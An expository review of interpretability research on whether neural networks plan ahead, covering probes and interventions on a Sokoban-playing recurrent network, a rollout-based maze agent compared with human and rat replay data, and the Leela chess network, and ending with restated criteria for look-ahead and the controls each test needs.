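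In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on computer-generated levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The network learned from reward alone, without being given a model of what each move does or a search program for trying moves out.

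### Three layers, three ticks

The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Each layer updates a square's activations based on those of the square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights for every square. Information therefore spreads mostly one square at a time, although the network also passes a summary of the whole board from one update to the next.

There are three such layers, and the network runs all of them for three ticks before each move. If i is the current observation, s is the state kept from the previous move, and f is one run through the three layers, the new state is

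s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i).

The layers run in order within each tick, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick. The network therefore runs through 3 layers × 3 ticks = 9 sequential stages before each move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. A ResNet, a deep feedforward network with no memory between moves, solved 96 per cent. An agent with a built-in way to simulate future moves solved 84 per cent.

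Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour. They said a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time, and their network did all three. They argued against definitions that depend on an agent's inner workings, asking whether a network that imitated a planning program almost perfectly should be excluded. But behaviour alone can't show whether an agent looks ahead, because that depends on what the agent represents, so later researchers looked inside the network.

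### Unrolling the repetitions

In a thinking step, the network sees the same observation again and its chosen move is not carried out. Each step has nine stages, so six thinking steps add 54 stages. The step whose move is carried out adds nine more, for a total of 63.

We can write those stages out as a single network. Six thinking steps and one ordinary step make 21 ticks, so the first move depends on

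s₂₁ = f(s₂₀, i), s₂₀ = f(s₁₉, i), …, s₁ = f(s₀, i).

Substituting each equation into the one before it, which computer scientists call *unrolling*, removes the loop and leaves a feedforward network of 63 layers, three for each tick. Layers 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 61 share one set of weights, layers 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 62 share a second, and layers 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 63 share a third. Every layer also reads the observation and the output of the layer three places before it.

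The unrolled network computes the same activations in one pass, so a deep enough feedforward network can do anything the recurrent network does by repeating steps. Repetition still lets an experimenter lengthen the computation without changing the weights or supplying new information.

Sharing weights was not essential to good play either. When Guez and colleagues replaced the three repeated layers with nine different layers that each ran once per move, the network learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level. A single layer repeated nine times performed worse, though it also had far fewer weights.

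### What the extra steps change

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and gave it thinking steps at the start of each level. Six steps raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent. Beyond sixteen steps (144 extra stages), the success rate dropped slightly.

To find out what happened during those steps, they trained a probe to predict, for each square, which direction a box would next be pushed off it, if at all. Drawn on the board, these predictions form arrows leading from boxes to targets. The probe scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed and false arrows, and it predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 moves before they happened.

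An arrow shows the direction of a push but not when it will happen, so this is a less specific forecast than an ordered list of 50 moves. The walls also rule out many directions in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a similar probe on the raw board to check how much a probe could compute by itself. It did far worse than probes trained on the network's activations.

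Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the arrows. If h is the activation at a square and p holds the probe's weights for, say, "up", the smallest change that raises the probe's score for "up" to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖².

They made this change at the square of a box and set the scores for the other directions to zero. The box then went the new way in 49 per cent of cases. Many of the failures came from pushes that would have trapped the box against a wall. When they counted a case as a success if the network could be redirected to any of the three alternative directions without an obvious trap, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

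A second probe read the *player's* future moves with an F1 of 72, but using that probe to alter the activations changed the player's move in only 7 per cent of cases. Although both probes predicted well, the network's choices depended much more on the information the first one read.

Over the thinking steps, the chains of arrows grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with six thinking steps, the extra time led it to delay pushing the first box onto a target. Without that time, it made the push about four moves too early and blocked a later box.

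The agreement measure compares the arrows with the network's eventual moves, so it counts early arrows as errors even if they showed a workable plan that the network later replaced. A rising score therefore shows only that the network is settling on its moves, and the higher success rate is the evidence that those moves are better.

### Walking in circles

The network also sometimes takes extra time without being forced to. On some levels the player walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though every move slightly reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five moves.

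They suspected that the cycles give the network more ticks to develop its plan. On hard levels, the arrows scored 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at matching moments in other levels, so cycles began when the plan was poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points per move during cycles and by 0.60 elsewhere.

Three interventions support the explanation:

- Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles.
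- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the player followed the same route for at least the next 30 moves in 60 per cent or more of the levels.
- When they trained new networks that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, waiting replaced much of the walking, while the total time spent in cycles stayed about the same.

Some cycles may still be accidental, since not all of them disappeared. But the network takes more time where the plan needs more work, which is the part of the thinking-time criterion that Wimmer and colleagues tested in people. The forced thinking steps test the other part, whether more time improves the choice.

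### The same game in a single pass

The ResNet serves as a comparison because it cannot take thinking steps. It computes everything afresh at each move, so it gives the same answer when shown the same board twice. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a smaller recurrent network with one layer and one tick per move.

| Network | Medium levels solved | F1 of the arrows | Effect of thinking steps |
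|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, three ticks | 77 per cent | 86 (hard levels) | More levels solved, longer and more accurate plans |
| One layer, one tick | Fewer than the ResNet | 72 (medium levels) | More levels solved, better plans, but no shift towards levels with longer solutions |
| ResNet | 59 per cent | 85 (medium levels) | Cannot take them |

The ResNet's activations contain a long plan. A probe that read all the layers together predicted pushes 50 moves ahead with about 80 per cent accuracy. The accuracy of single-layer probes rose through the early and middle layers but never exceeded 64 per cent, which suggests that different layers hold different parts of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the plan forms across the layers within one forward pass.

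The ResNet meets the content criterion about as well as the recurrent network does, although the thinking-time criterion cannot be applied to it. A network can therefore represent a distant future without being able to use extra time. The ResNet's lower success rate might reflect poorer plans, but the two networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of repetition.

### How a plan grows

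Bush and colleagues followed the arrows tick by tick in another network of the same design. In their examples, a plan grows forwards from a box in some places and backwards from a target in others, and several routes grow in parallel. Five thinking steps gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the arrows became more accurate over those ticks.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this growth to particular weights. Each of the three layers holds 32 numbers per square. The values of one of these numbers across the whole board form a *channel*, so the network has 96 channels. In 20 of them, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed in a particular direction, such as right. Other channels do the same for the player or combine several directions. The researchers call these *path channels*.

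As a simplified example of how the weights build a route, suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 7. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6.

| Stage | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

One group of weights detects the box and the target in the observation and marks the squares beside them. A second group copies each mark to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The two chains meet after three stages, whereas a single chain from the box would take six. In the real network, further weights allow a chain to turn a corner, but they are weaker than those that extend it straight, so a chain tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the chain.

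The network builds the map from both ends. The first and last pushes appear at the same time and the middle ones appear last, so the growth is neither a forward sweep nor a reverse replay. The finished map still contains the order of play, which anyone can recover by following the arrows from the box. It represents all the pushes simultaneously, as the code in the prefrontal recordings does.

The map would become ambiguous if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with separate channels for moves up to about ten ahead and for later moves. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

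To test how much the path channels matter, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from one step to the next, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. The network's success rate fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

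### Abandoning a blocked route

A chain that grows one square at a time can run into a dead end. The path-channels study describes a 20 × 20 level in which this happens. The chain growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The weights favour going straight, so it continues to a wall, turns there, and soon hits a second wall.

The second wall produces a strong negative value. The weights that extend a plan copy negative values as well as positive ones, so this one spreads back along the route towards the junction and weakens the marks on the way. The other direction at the junction, which the stronger route had been suppressing, then becomes active. A new chain grows from it and joins the one coming from the box.

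Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by forcing the value at the wall to be positive. The network kept the route, which ran straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a mark had lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Reversing the neighbour's sign prevented the loss in 85 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 49 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

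When the researchers altered the network's information about a single square far along the route, the rest of the plan changed to fit. This is strong evidence for the restated order criterion, which requires the choice to depend on intermediate steps that can follow one another in the environment. It also bears on the flexibility criterion, because the network changed its route without any change to its weights. In Bush's examples, the plan also adjusted when the researchers made walls appear and disappear during a level, which had never happened in training.

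Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plan controls behaviour over a whole level. They designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could. The network normally chose the short path. They then altered its activations to represent that it would never use the short path and would begin on the long one. When they altered the third layer, the player took the long path in 99 per cent of cases and the box took it in 81 per cent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28 per cent of cases for the player and 4 per cent for the box.

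### Whether this is search

The researchers agree that the network represents and uses a plan, but have disagreed about whether it finds the plan by search. Bush and colleagues say the process resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. As evidence of evaluation, they show cases where the arrows first follow an appealing but impossible route, then switch to a longer one.

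In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more strictly, as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find a separate value for each plan, or several complete plans represented at once. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They acknowledge that the network could still be searching with different rules of thumb.

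The path-channels study, which shares several authors with the 2024 one, removes part of the objection. In a level with two equally good routes, the path channels at first represent both. Directions that compete for the same square inhibit each other, and within a few ticks the slightly stronger route suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this inhibition, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents competing plans and selects between them.

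Whether the network selects by value is less clear. The researchers treat the strength of a mark roughly as a value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But in one experiment, they started the network with two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route because its marks were stronger when they arrived. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter route.

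The network normally chooses short routes because they connect first. A search program that compared the costs of the two finished plans would have chosen the shorter one in both cases. On the stricter definition, then, the network does something close to search, but it takes the first route to connect instead of making a final comparison. This could reasonably be called search over pieces of a route, as long as the term isn't taken to mean that the network compares complete plans. Whether the network looks ahead doesn't depend on whether this counts as search, because look-ahead requires only that it represent future steps and use them to choose the present one.

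The path-channels account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the network decides which box to work on or why small changes to an obstacle sometimes alter the chosen route. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately, but all five had the same design and played the same game.

### An agent that chooses when to simulate

In the Sokoban network, planning developed out of ordinary updates to the board. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that simulates in the more familiar sense, by trying out imagined moves one after another. The agent must repeatedly find its way to a goal in a 4 × 4 maze, and the walls and goal change every 20 seconds.

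At each point, the agent can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or perform a *rollout*, which takes 120. In a rollout, it picks an imagined move according to its current preferences, predicts where the move would lead, and continues from there until it reaches the imagined goal or has made eight moves. The network then receives the sequence of imagined moves as an extra input, along with a signal for whether it reached the goal. The designers fixed how a rollout works and how long it takes, but the agent had to learn when to use one.

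After training, the agent performed rollouts in about 30 per cent of its updates, more often at the start of a journey and far from the goal. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts, and also when they shuffled the timing of rollouts but kept the number the same. When they forced it to perform a fixed number of rollouts before it set off, its routes became shorter with each additional rollout, up to at least 15.

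Each rollout also gives the recurrent network another update, which alone might have improved its choices. Controlling for this is especially important for the thinking-time criterion. The researchers repeated the experiment with the rollout results set to zero, so the network had the extra updates without the simulated paths. Its performance improved much less, so most of the benefit came from the content of the simulation.

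A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that rollout's first move, and one that failed made it less likely. This effect of the rollout's content closely fits the causal criterion, though it is less surprising than it would be in a brain, because the designers built a channel to carry the simulated path back to the network.

### The fit to people and rats

Jensen and colleagues compared the agent with 94 people who did the same task online. They estimated how long people spent thinking by subtracting the usual delay between seeing and acting from their response times. They measured this delay on trials that displayed the best path. Like the agent, people took longer when they were further from the goal, and also before their first move.

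The relationship was reliable but weak. Across a person's moves, thinking time correlated with the agent's probability of performing a rollout at r = 0.186, which corresponds to about 3.5 per cent of the variation. Distance to the goal predicted thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.272, or about 7 per cent of the variation. After the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation with the agent fell to 0.070, so the agent adds only a little beyond what distance predicts.

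The researchers reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats in an arena with movable barriers. They counted a replay as successful if it reached the goal without crossing a wall. A rat's next move matched the first step of a successful replay more often than that of an unsuccessful one. There was no reliable difference on trials where the rat couldn't know the goal's location and so couldn't tell a good path from a bad one.

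This approach helps with the problem that Ormond and colleagues raised for the choice criterion, because the rollout model predicts which replays should attract the animal to a path and which should repel it. The model can therefore account for a rat rejecting a replayed path without treating every mismatch between replay and choice as evidence of planning.

The comparison is still correlational, because a rat inclined to take a good route might both replay it and follow it. To reduce this problem, Jensen and colleagues looked at series of three or more replays during a single pause. Later replays in a series were more likely to reach the goal, as expected if each replay improved the plan behind the next. The difference from the first replay was clear for the third (p = 0.009) but not for the second (p = 0.068). Rats may also tend to stop replaying after a success, and this would affect which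 replays come later in a series.

The rat data did not support the claim about thinking time itself, because the time the rats spent at the previous reward was unrelated to the distance to the next goal. The rats had to finish eating and then wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward to become available, so they could have planned during that time without delaying it.

### Repeated layers and filler tokens in transformers

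A transformer can also repeat its layers, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. It could then take thinking steps in the same sense as the Sokoban network. If its repeated layers are unrolled, it is an ordinary transformer whose layers share weights.

*Filler tokens* differ from extra recurrent steps, although people often discuss them as extra thinking time. They are meaningless text, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. They add token positions but no layers. If a model has three layers, a thousand dots still leave only three layers between the question and the answer, because nothing in the top layer at one dot can reach the bottom layer at the next. The model can use the dots to do more work in parallel, such as checking many pairs of numbers at once, but not to revise a result a thousand times.

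Written reasoning adds sequential stages because each chosen word carries some of the top layer's results back to the bottom layer. Filler tokens, such as dots, carry no such results because they are fixed in advance. If filler tokens improved performance, that would show that the model had needed more parallel computation, but not that it had planned more steps ahead.

Even when a method adds stages, training may not teach the network to use them, as Xu and colleagues found when they gave their small transformer more layers. Taufeeque and colleagues also cite Knutson and colleagues, who argue that networks that can vary how long they compute generalise poorly and do not learn correct algorithms.

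### Extending a plan or sharpening an answer

Extra repetitions can improve a choice by *extending* a plan to steps the network had not yet represented, or by *sharpening* a choice among options it represented from the start. In the chain of links from A to I, each round extended the path, whereas the spacetime attractor's updates mainly sharpened steps it had represented faintly from the start. A graph of accuracy against the number of repetitions could look the same in both cases.

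The Sokoban network does both: its chains of arrows grow longer, and its competing routes then suppress one another. But extra thinking steps can extend a plan only up to a limit. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on zigzag levels of increasing size, replacing its output stage with a simpler one that could handle larger boards. It solved levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however many thinking steps it took.

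The path-channels study explains why. The marks fade as they spread, so on a large board a chain fades out before it connects. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. The original network had enough time, but its signal was too weak because it had trained only on small boards. So the number of repetitions doesn't determine how far a recurrent network looks ahead, just as the number of layers doesn't determine this for a transformer.

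Too many thinking steps can also hurt performance. The network could solve one of the larger levels with anything from 0 to 16 steps but not with 32 or more, while another needed 128. Someone who tested only one number of steps could conclude that thinking helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on the number they chose.

### What the thinking-time criterion can establish

The thinking-time criterion applies to a recurrent network much as it does to an animal, and the evidence is better because an experimenter can add time without adding information, count the extra stages exactly, and compare the same network with and without them. The Sokoban network meets both parts of the criterion.

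A single forward pass has a fixed number of steps, so researchers cannot give the network more steps and compare the results. They could compare a shallow network with a deeper one, but the two would have different weights and might have learned different methods. Reading a network's preferences layer by layer shows how its answer develops, but not whether more layers would have improved it. The criterion should therefore not count against Leela, the ResNet or a language model producing a single token.

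Meeting the criterion does not show that a network simulates a path in order, because many calculations improve with repetition without representing any future state. For example, repeatedly replacing x with (x + 2/x)/2 brings x closer to the square root of 2. Starting from 1, the results are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. More repetitions give a better answer, and a rule that stopped only when the answer no longer changed would also spend longer on worse starting guesses, so it would meet both halves of the criterion without look-ahead.

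The evidence that the Sokoban network looks ahead is the arrows, the interventions that redirect them, and the way a blocked square changes the rest of the route. The rollout agent appears to look ahead because it loses most of the benefit when the simulated paths no longer reach the network. If the researchers had measured only performance against thinking time, their results would have been equally consistent with a network that was slowly settling on a learned response.

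## The criteria restated, with the controls each one needs

Six of the seven criteria for animals still work for a single forward pass. Content, flexibility and cause keep their original form. Precedence and order need new wording because the original versions rely on time. Choice also needs new wording, because a network can represent a good sequence of moves and still play something else. The thinking-time criterion does not apply because a pass has a fixed number of stages, although it remains useful for recurrent networks.

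| Criterion | Form used for animals | Form for a single pass | Test | Result that counts against look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content: kept | The activity represents states or actions that have not yet occurred | The same, for something beyond the move or token being chosen | Train a probe and compare it with baselines on the same inputs | The baselines do as well |
| Precedence: restated | The activity comes before the choice or movement | The representation is upstream of the choice and feeds into it | Patch it, one layer at a time | Patching every copy leaves the choice unchanged |
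| Order: restated | The steps are represented one after another | The choice depends on intermediate steps that fit together as the environment allows | Replace one intermediate step with a step from another path | The choice ignores the replacement |
| Choice: restated | What is represented predicts what is then chosen | Representing a good path makes its first step more likely | Remove the path and measure the first step's probability | The probability stays the same or rises |
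| Flexibility: kept | The path changes with the goal or the available routes, without lengthy retraining | The same, with the weights frozen | Detour test | The represented path and the choice stay as they were |
| Cause: kept | Altering the activity alters the choice as its content predicts | The same | Write in a different future step | Random changes of the same size do as well |
| Thinking time: dropped | The activity increases when deliberation is useful, or more time improves the choice | None | None within one pass | None |

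The choice and cause criteria now each require a different intervention. Removing a path shows whether it was supporting its first step. Writing in another path is a stricter test, because the network should then favour the new path's first step, not merely play worse.

### Shuffles and probe baselines

Replay researchers scramble their data to check that a decoded path is not just noise. They can reassign the spikes among the cells or, as Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe, move the cells' place fields around the track. With a threshold of 5 per cent, a thousand candidate events containing no replay would produce about fifty apparent replays, so the number of apparent replays must also exceed the number expected by chance.

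The type of shuffle affects which events count as replay. A shuffle that spreads one cell's spikes across several cells makes the spikes more independent than they are in a real brain. Ordinary activity can then score higher than the shuffled data and be mistaken for replay. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest running several types of shuffle and accepting only the events that pass them all.

Probe baselines measure how much of the future the probe computes itself rather than reads from the network. One baseline applies the probe to an untrained copy of the network, as in the tests on Leela. The other applies it to the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. Their simplest probe read 32 numbers from one square of one layer and chose among five answers, which takes only 160 weights. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved this probe but considerably improved the raw-input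 probe. The network had evidently already gathered the relevant information at each square, while the raw input for a square describes only what is on it.

A baseline also has to use the same positions as the probe it checks. The probe is less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, where Leela finds the right move and then switches to a wrong one, but Sandmann and colleagues found that probes on untrained networks also did worse on these puzzles. Part of the drop therefore comes from the puzzles being harder for any probe, and weaker look-ahead can explain at most the rest.

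The closest equivalent of an untrained network in rat research is a recording made before the animal has seen the maze, since both have the machinery without the experience. The dispute over preplay is largely about what such recordings contain. The closest equivalent of a shuffle for a network would be to randomly reassign the answers among the boards and retrain the probe, which shows how well the probe can do from answer frequencies alone.

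These baselines don't rule out a probe that combines facts about the present board into a future move the network never represents. A trained network computes many of these facts, like which squares a rook attacks, that neither the raw input nor an untrained network provides in a convenient form. An earlier version of the same network, saved partway through training, is a closer comparison. Bush and colleagues saved a version every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans were easier to read also improved more when given thinking steps, but this is only a correlation.

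### A readable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen give a case in which even a perfect probe is not evidence of look-ahead. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After it writes 2, a probe can predict the 6, but the model does not need the 6 to write 4.

The raw-input baseline catches this case because the last number determines all the later ones. But a baseline that reads only the last number would miss a slightly more capable model that can continue any sequence with a constant step. This model computes the current number n and the step d from the earlier numbers, then writes n + d. A probe can combine n and d into n + 2d, the number after next. When n = 2, the probe correctly predicts 6 if d = 2 and 8 if d = 3. The last number is 2 in both cases, so the baseline fails and the probe appears to have found a plan.

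An intervention could make the mistake worse. If a researcher shifts the activation in the direction that the probe decodes as 8 instead of 6, n or d also rises. The model's next number then goes up, as if the model had been planning for 8. A sound test has to change the future item without changing the facts about the present. No such test is possible in this model because the activations contain nothing about the later number beyond n and d. Hanna and Ameisen could come much closer with "an accountant" because they altered features that promote the noun and left the description in the prompt unchanged.

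### Random interventions and matched inputs

Random changes of similar size show how much of an intervention's effect comes from damage alone. Hanna and Ameisen switched off as many randomly chosen features as they had switched off in the real experiment. This occasionally hurt the models' choice of article, but boosting random features never improved it. An intervention that corrects or redirects a choice is therefore stronger evidence than one that spoils it.

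A control that uses random directions needs several of them. When Bush and colleagues tried to send the Sokoban player down a longer path, random directions in the third layer succeeded 28 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation across the five they tried was 38 percentage points, so a researcher who tried only one could have drawn almost any conclusion. The comparison also shows that the evidence is weaker in the first layer. For sending a *box* the long way, the probe's directions beat the random ones easily in the third layer, but only by 56 to 32 per cent in the first.

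Random changes used as a control also need to go through the same selection as the changes being tested. Sandmann and colleagues tried twelve strengths for each direction that made Leela more or less cautious. The best of twelve will look good partly by luck, so they chose the strength on half of the puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this over 200 random splits. They did the same with fifty random directions.

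Activation patching needs a matched *input* for a similar reason. Activations from an unrelated chess position would change hundreds of facts at once, so the result would provide little evidence about future moves. Jenner and colleagues avoided this by making small changes to the position that barely affected a weaker network's output. The weaker network served as a check for simple cues. If its output had shifted too, the stronger network might have been responding to something obvious about the present board.

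Even when the altered input is well matched to the original, patching in its activations also carries over its own answer. In Cruz's experiments, squares unrelated to the best line suddenly mattered in the last layer. The square responsible was usually the one the network would have moved to on the altered board. Patching it introduced a competing move, which lowered the original move's probability without removing any of its support. Checking which other moves gain probability would distinguish this competition from a real loss of support.

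### When a network has absorbed the results of search

The alternative explanation that is hardest to exclude is that a network has learned to predict the results of a search without learning to search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on evaluations by Stockfish, a chess program that searches. "Without search" in the title means only that the trained network chose moves with no search program attached. Jenner and colleagues note that the network resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally.

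Leela's training raises the same doubt. Its search program tries out lines of play and counts how often it visits each possible first move, and the network learns to reproduce each move's share of the visits. If 800 of 1,000 visits went to a knight sacrifice, the network's target for that move would be 0.8.

In the simplest version of the rival explanation, the network has stored links from board patterns to good moves. Such a network would contain no usable representation of a later move, so the evidence that Leela's choice depends on the third move's square counts against this version. The training target also counts against it, because the visit shares cover only first moves and the network could not have copied its information about the third move from them.

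Neither point rules out a subtler version. Leela also trained on positions from later in each game, where the move to learn may have been the rook's checkmate on h4 itself. It could learn to recognise the conditions for that checkmate two moves early and associate them with a sacrifice on g6. Such a network would represent a future move and use it, which satisfies the definition of look-ahead. But it would not have worked out that the sacrifice leads to the checkmate, and it could fail in positions where the same pattern did not lead to checkmate. Cruz's experiments leave this possibility open.

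Two results from Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela has not simply stored the answers. The first concerns puzzles where an intermediate layer finds the right move but Leela plays a different one. In 77.5 per cent of these, the next-to-last layer is closer than the final output to what search would produce. Those positions most likely never came up in training, so an intermediate layer was finding answers that the network had probably never been given. The second result shows how much of search the network lacks. Leela has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. When the researchers applied it to the boards that would follow each move, it rated the correct move above the one Leela played in 97 per cent of these puzzles, so looking one move ahead and running the network again would usually have corrected the error.

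Neither result rules out generalisation from similar positions. The Sokoban network is less open to this explanation because it learned from reward alone, with no search results to learn from. It could still have stored habits that worked in similar levels, so it needs the same further test.

### A detour test for a network with frozen weights

The further test is a version of the blocked corridor. It changes one thing that matters several steps ahead, leaves everything near the first choice unchanged, and checks whether both the represented path and the choice change. The weights stay frozen so that the network cannot learn the new answer.

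Suppose a network receives a list of one-way links and has to choose a first step towards a goal. Two routes leave the start:

- start → L1 → L2 → L3 → goal
- start → R1 → R2 → R3 → dead end

The right choice is L1. The experimenter then swaps the last two links, so that L3 leads to the dead end and R3 leads to the goal, which makes R1 the right choice. Swapping links works better than deleting one because every place keeps the same number of links in and out, and all the links within three steps of the start are unchanged. A network that uses only link counts or the start of each route therefore cannot detect the swap. One that copies the answer from the most similar list it has seen will tend to keep choosing L1.

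A probe trained on other lists should now decode R2 and R3 as upcoming steps, and the network should switch to R1. If the choice switches but the represented path does not, the network may have used a shortcut, or the probe may be detecting something incidental. If the path switches but the choice does not, the path may have no effect on the choice, or something else may outweigh it, as caution does in Leela. The experimenter should therefore measure the change in R1's probability as well as which step the network ranks first.

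Three additions would make other explanations of the result less plausible. Swapping two links that lie on neither route should change nothing. Varying the swap's distance from the start would show how far the network's look-ahead reaches. Copying the state that represents "R3 leads to the goal", along with the matching state for L3, into a run on the original list should shift the choice towards R1. A network can pass the first part of the test by generalising well from its training, but it is much harder to see how it could pass this last part without combining the steps.

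The change in a detour test has to appear in the input. If the rules of chess were slightly different, as Cruz proposes, a frozen network would receive no information that bishops now move differently, so its failure would not be evidence about look-ahead. A rat likewise cannot plan around a barrier it has never encountered. Adding a blocking piece is a fairer change. In the example where a rook goes from d4 to h4 to give checkmate, a white pawn on e4 would stop the rook but leave the knight's sacrifice and the capture available. Jenner and colleagues' altered boards already change Leela's choice in a comparable way, but they used those boards as a source of activations for patching. A detour test would also check whether the probe now decodes the new best line.

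To test a language model, we could tell it in one prompt that the word "bookkeeper" has replaced "accountant", and in another that the reverse has happened. Both prompts contain the same words, and both can describe the person as someone who handles financial records. A model that uses the coming noun to choose the article should write "a" after the first prompt and "an" after the second. This tests only one word of look-ahead, but it changes the route without changing the description.

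Bush and colleagues came closest to a detour test when they altered walls partway through Sokoban levels. In all five examples where a new wall blocked the planned route, the network formed another plan. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, it changed its plan in only three of five. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. A missed shortcut is weaker evidence against look-ahead than a missed obstacle, because the old plan still works. The ten levels were hand-made illustrations without success rates. The researchers also did not hold local cues constant, since the new walls blocked obvious routes.

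### Scores for rats and networks

The table applies the animal form of each criterion to the rats and the restated form to the networks. It keeps the thinking-time criterion for the rats and the Sokoban network, which can both take extra time. The open-arena experiment is Pfeiffer and Foster's, and the eight-arm maze experiment is Gillespie's.

| Criterion | Rat experiments | Chess network | Language models | Sokoban network |
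|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Met in the open arena, not met in the eight-arm maze | Met for the third move, less clearly for later ones | Met: the noun before its article | Met: pushes up to 50 moves ahead |
| Precedence | Met: rats were still stationary | Met: patching the third move's square weakens the first move | Met: noun features feed into the article | Met: redirected arrows redirect boxes |
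| Order | Met in the open arena | Untested: no chain shown through the third move | Untested | Met: altering one square changes the rest of the route |
| Choice | Met in the open arena, not met in the eight-arm maze | Met, even when another move wins | Met where the article is "an" | Met: marking a path as unused steers the player off it |
| Flexibility | Met for new goals and moved barriers, not met in the eight-arm maze | Untested: the choice changes, but the represented line is unchecked | Met for a new rhyme in Claude, untested for a changed route | Met for blocked routes, in a few hand-made levels |
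| Cause | Untested: pulses disrupt every path alike | Met for weakening a line, untested for writing in another | Met for the article, disputed for whole lines in open models | Met: altered plans send players and boxes the long way |
| Thinking time | Not met in the open arena: equal rates whether or not planning could help | Dropped | Dropped | Met: extra steps improve plans and solve more levels |
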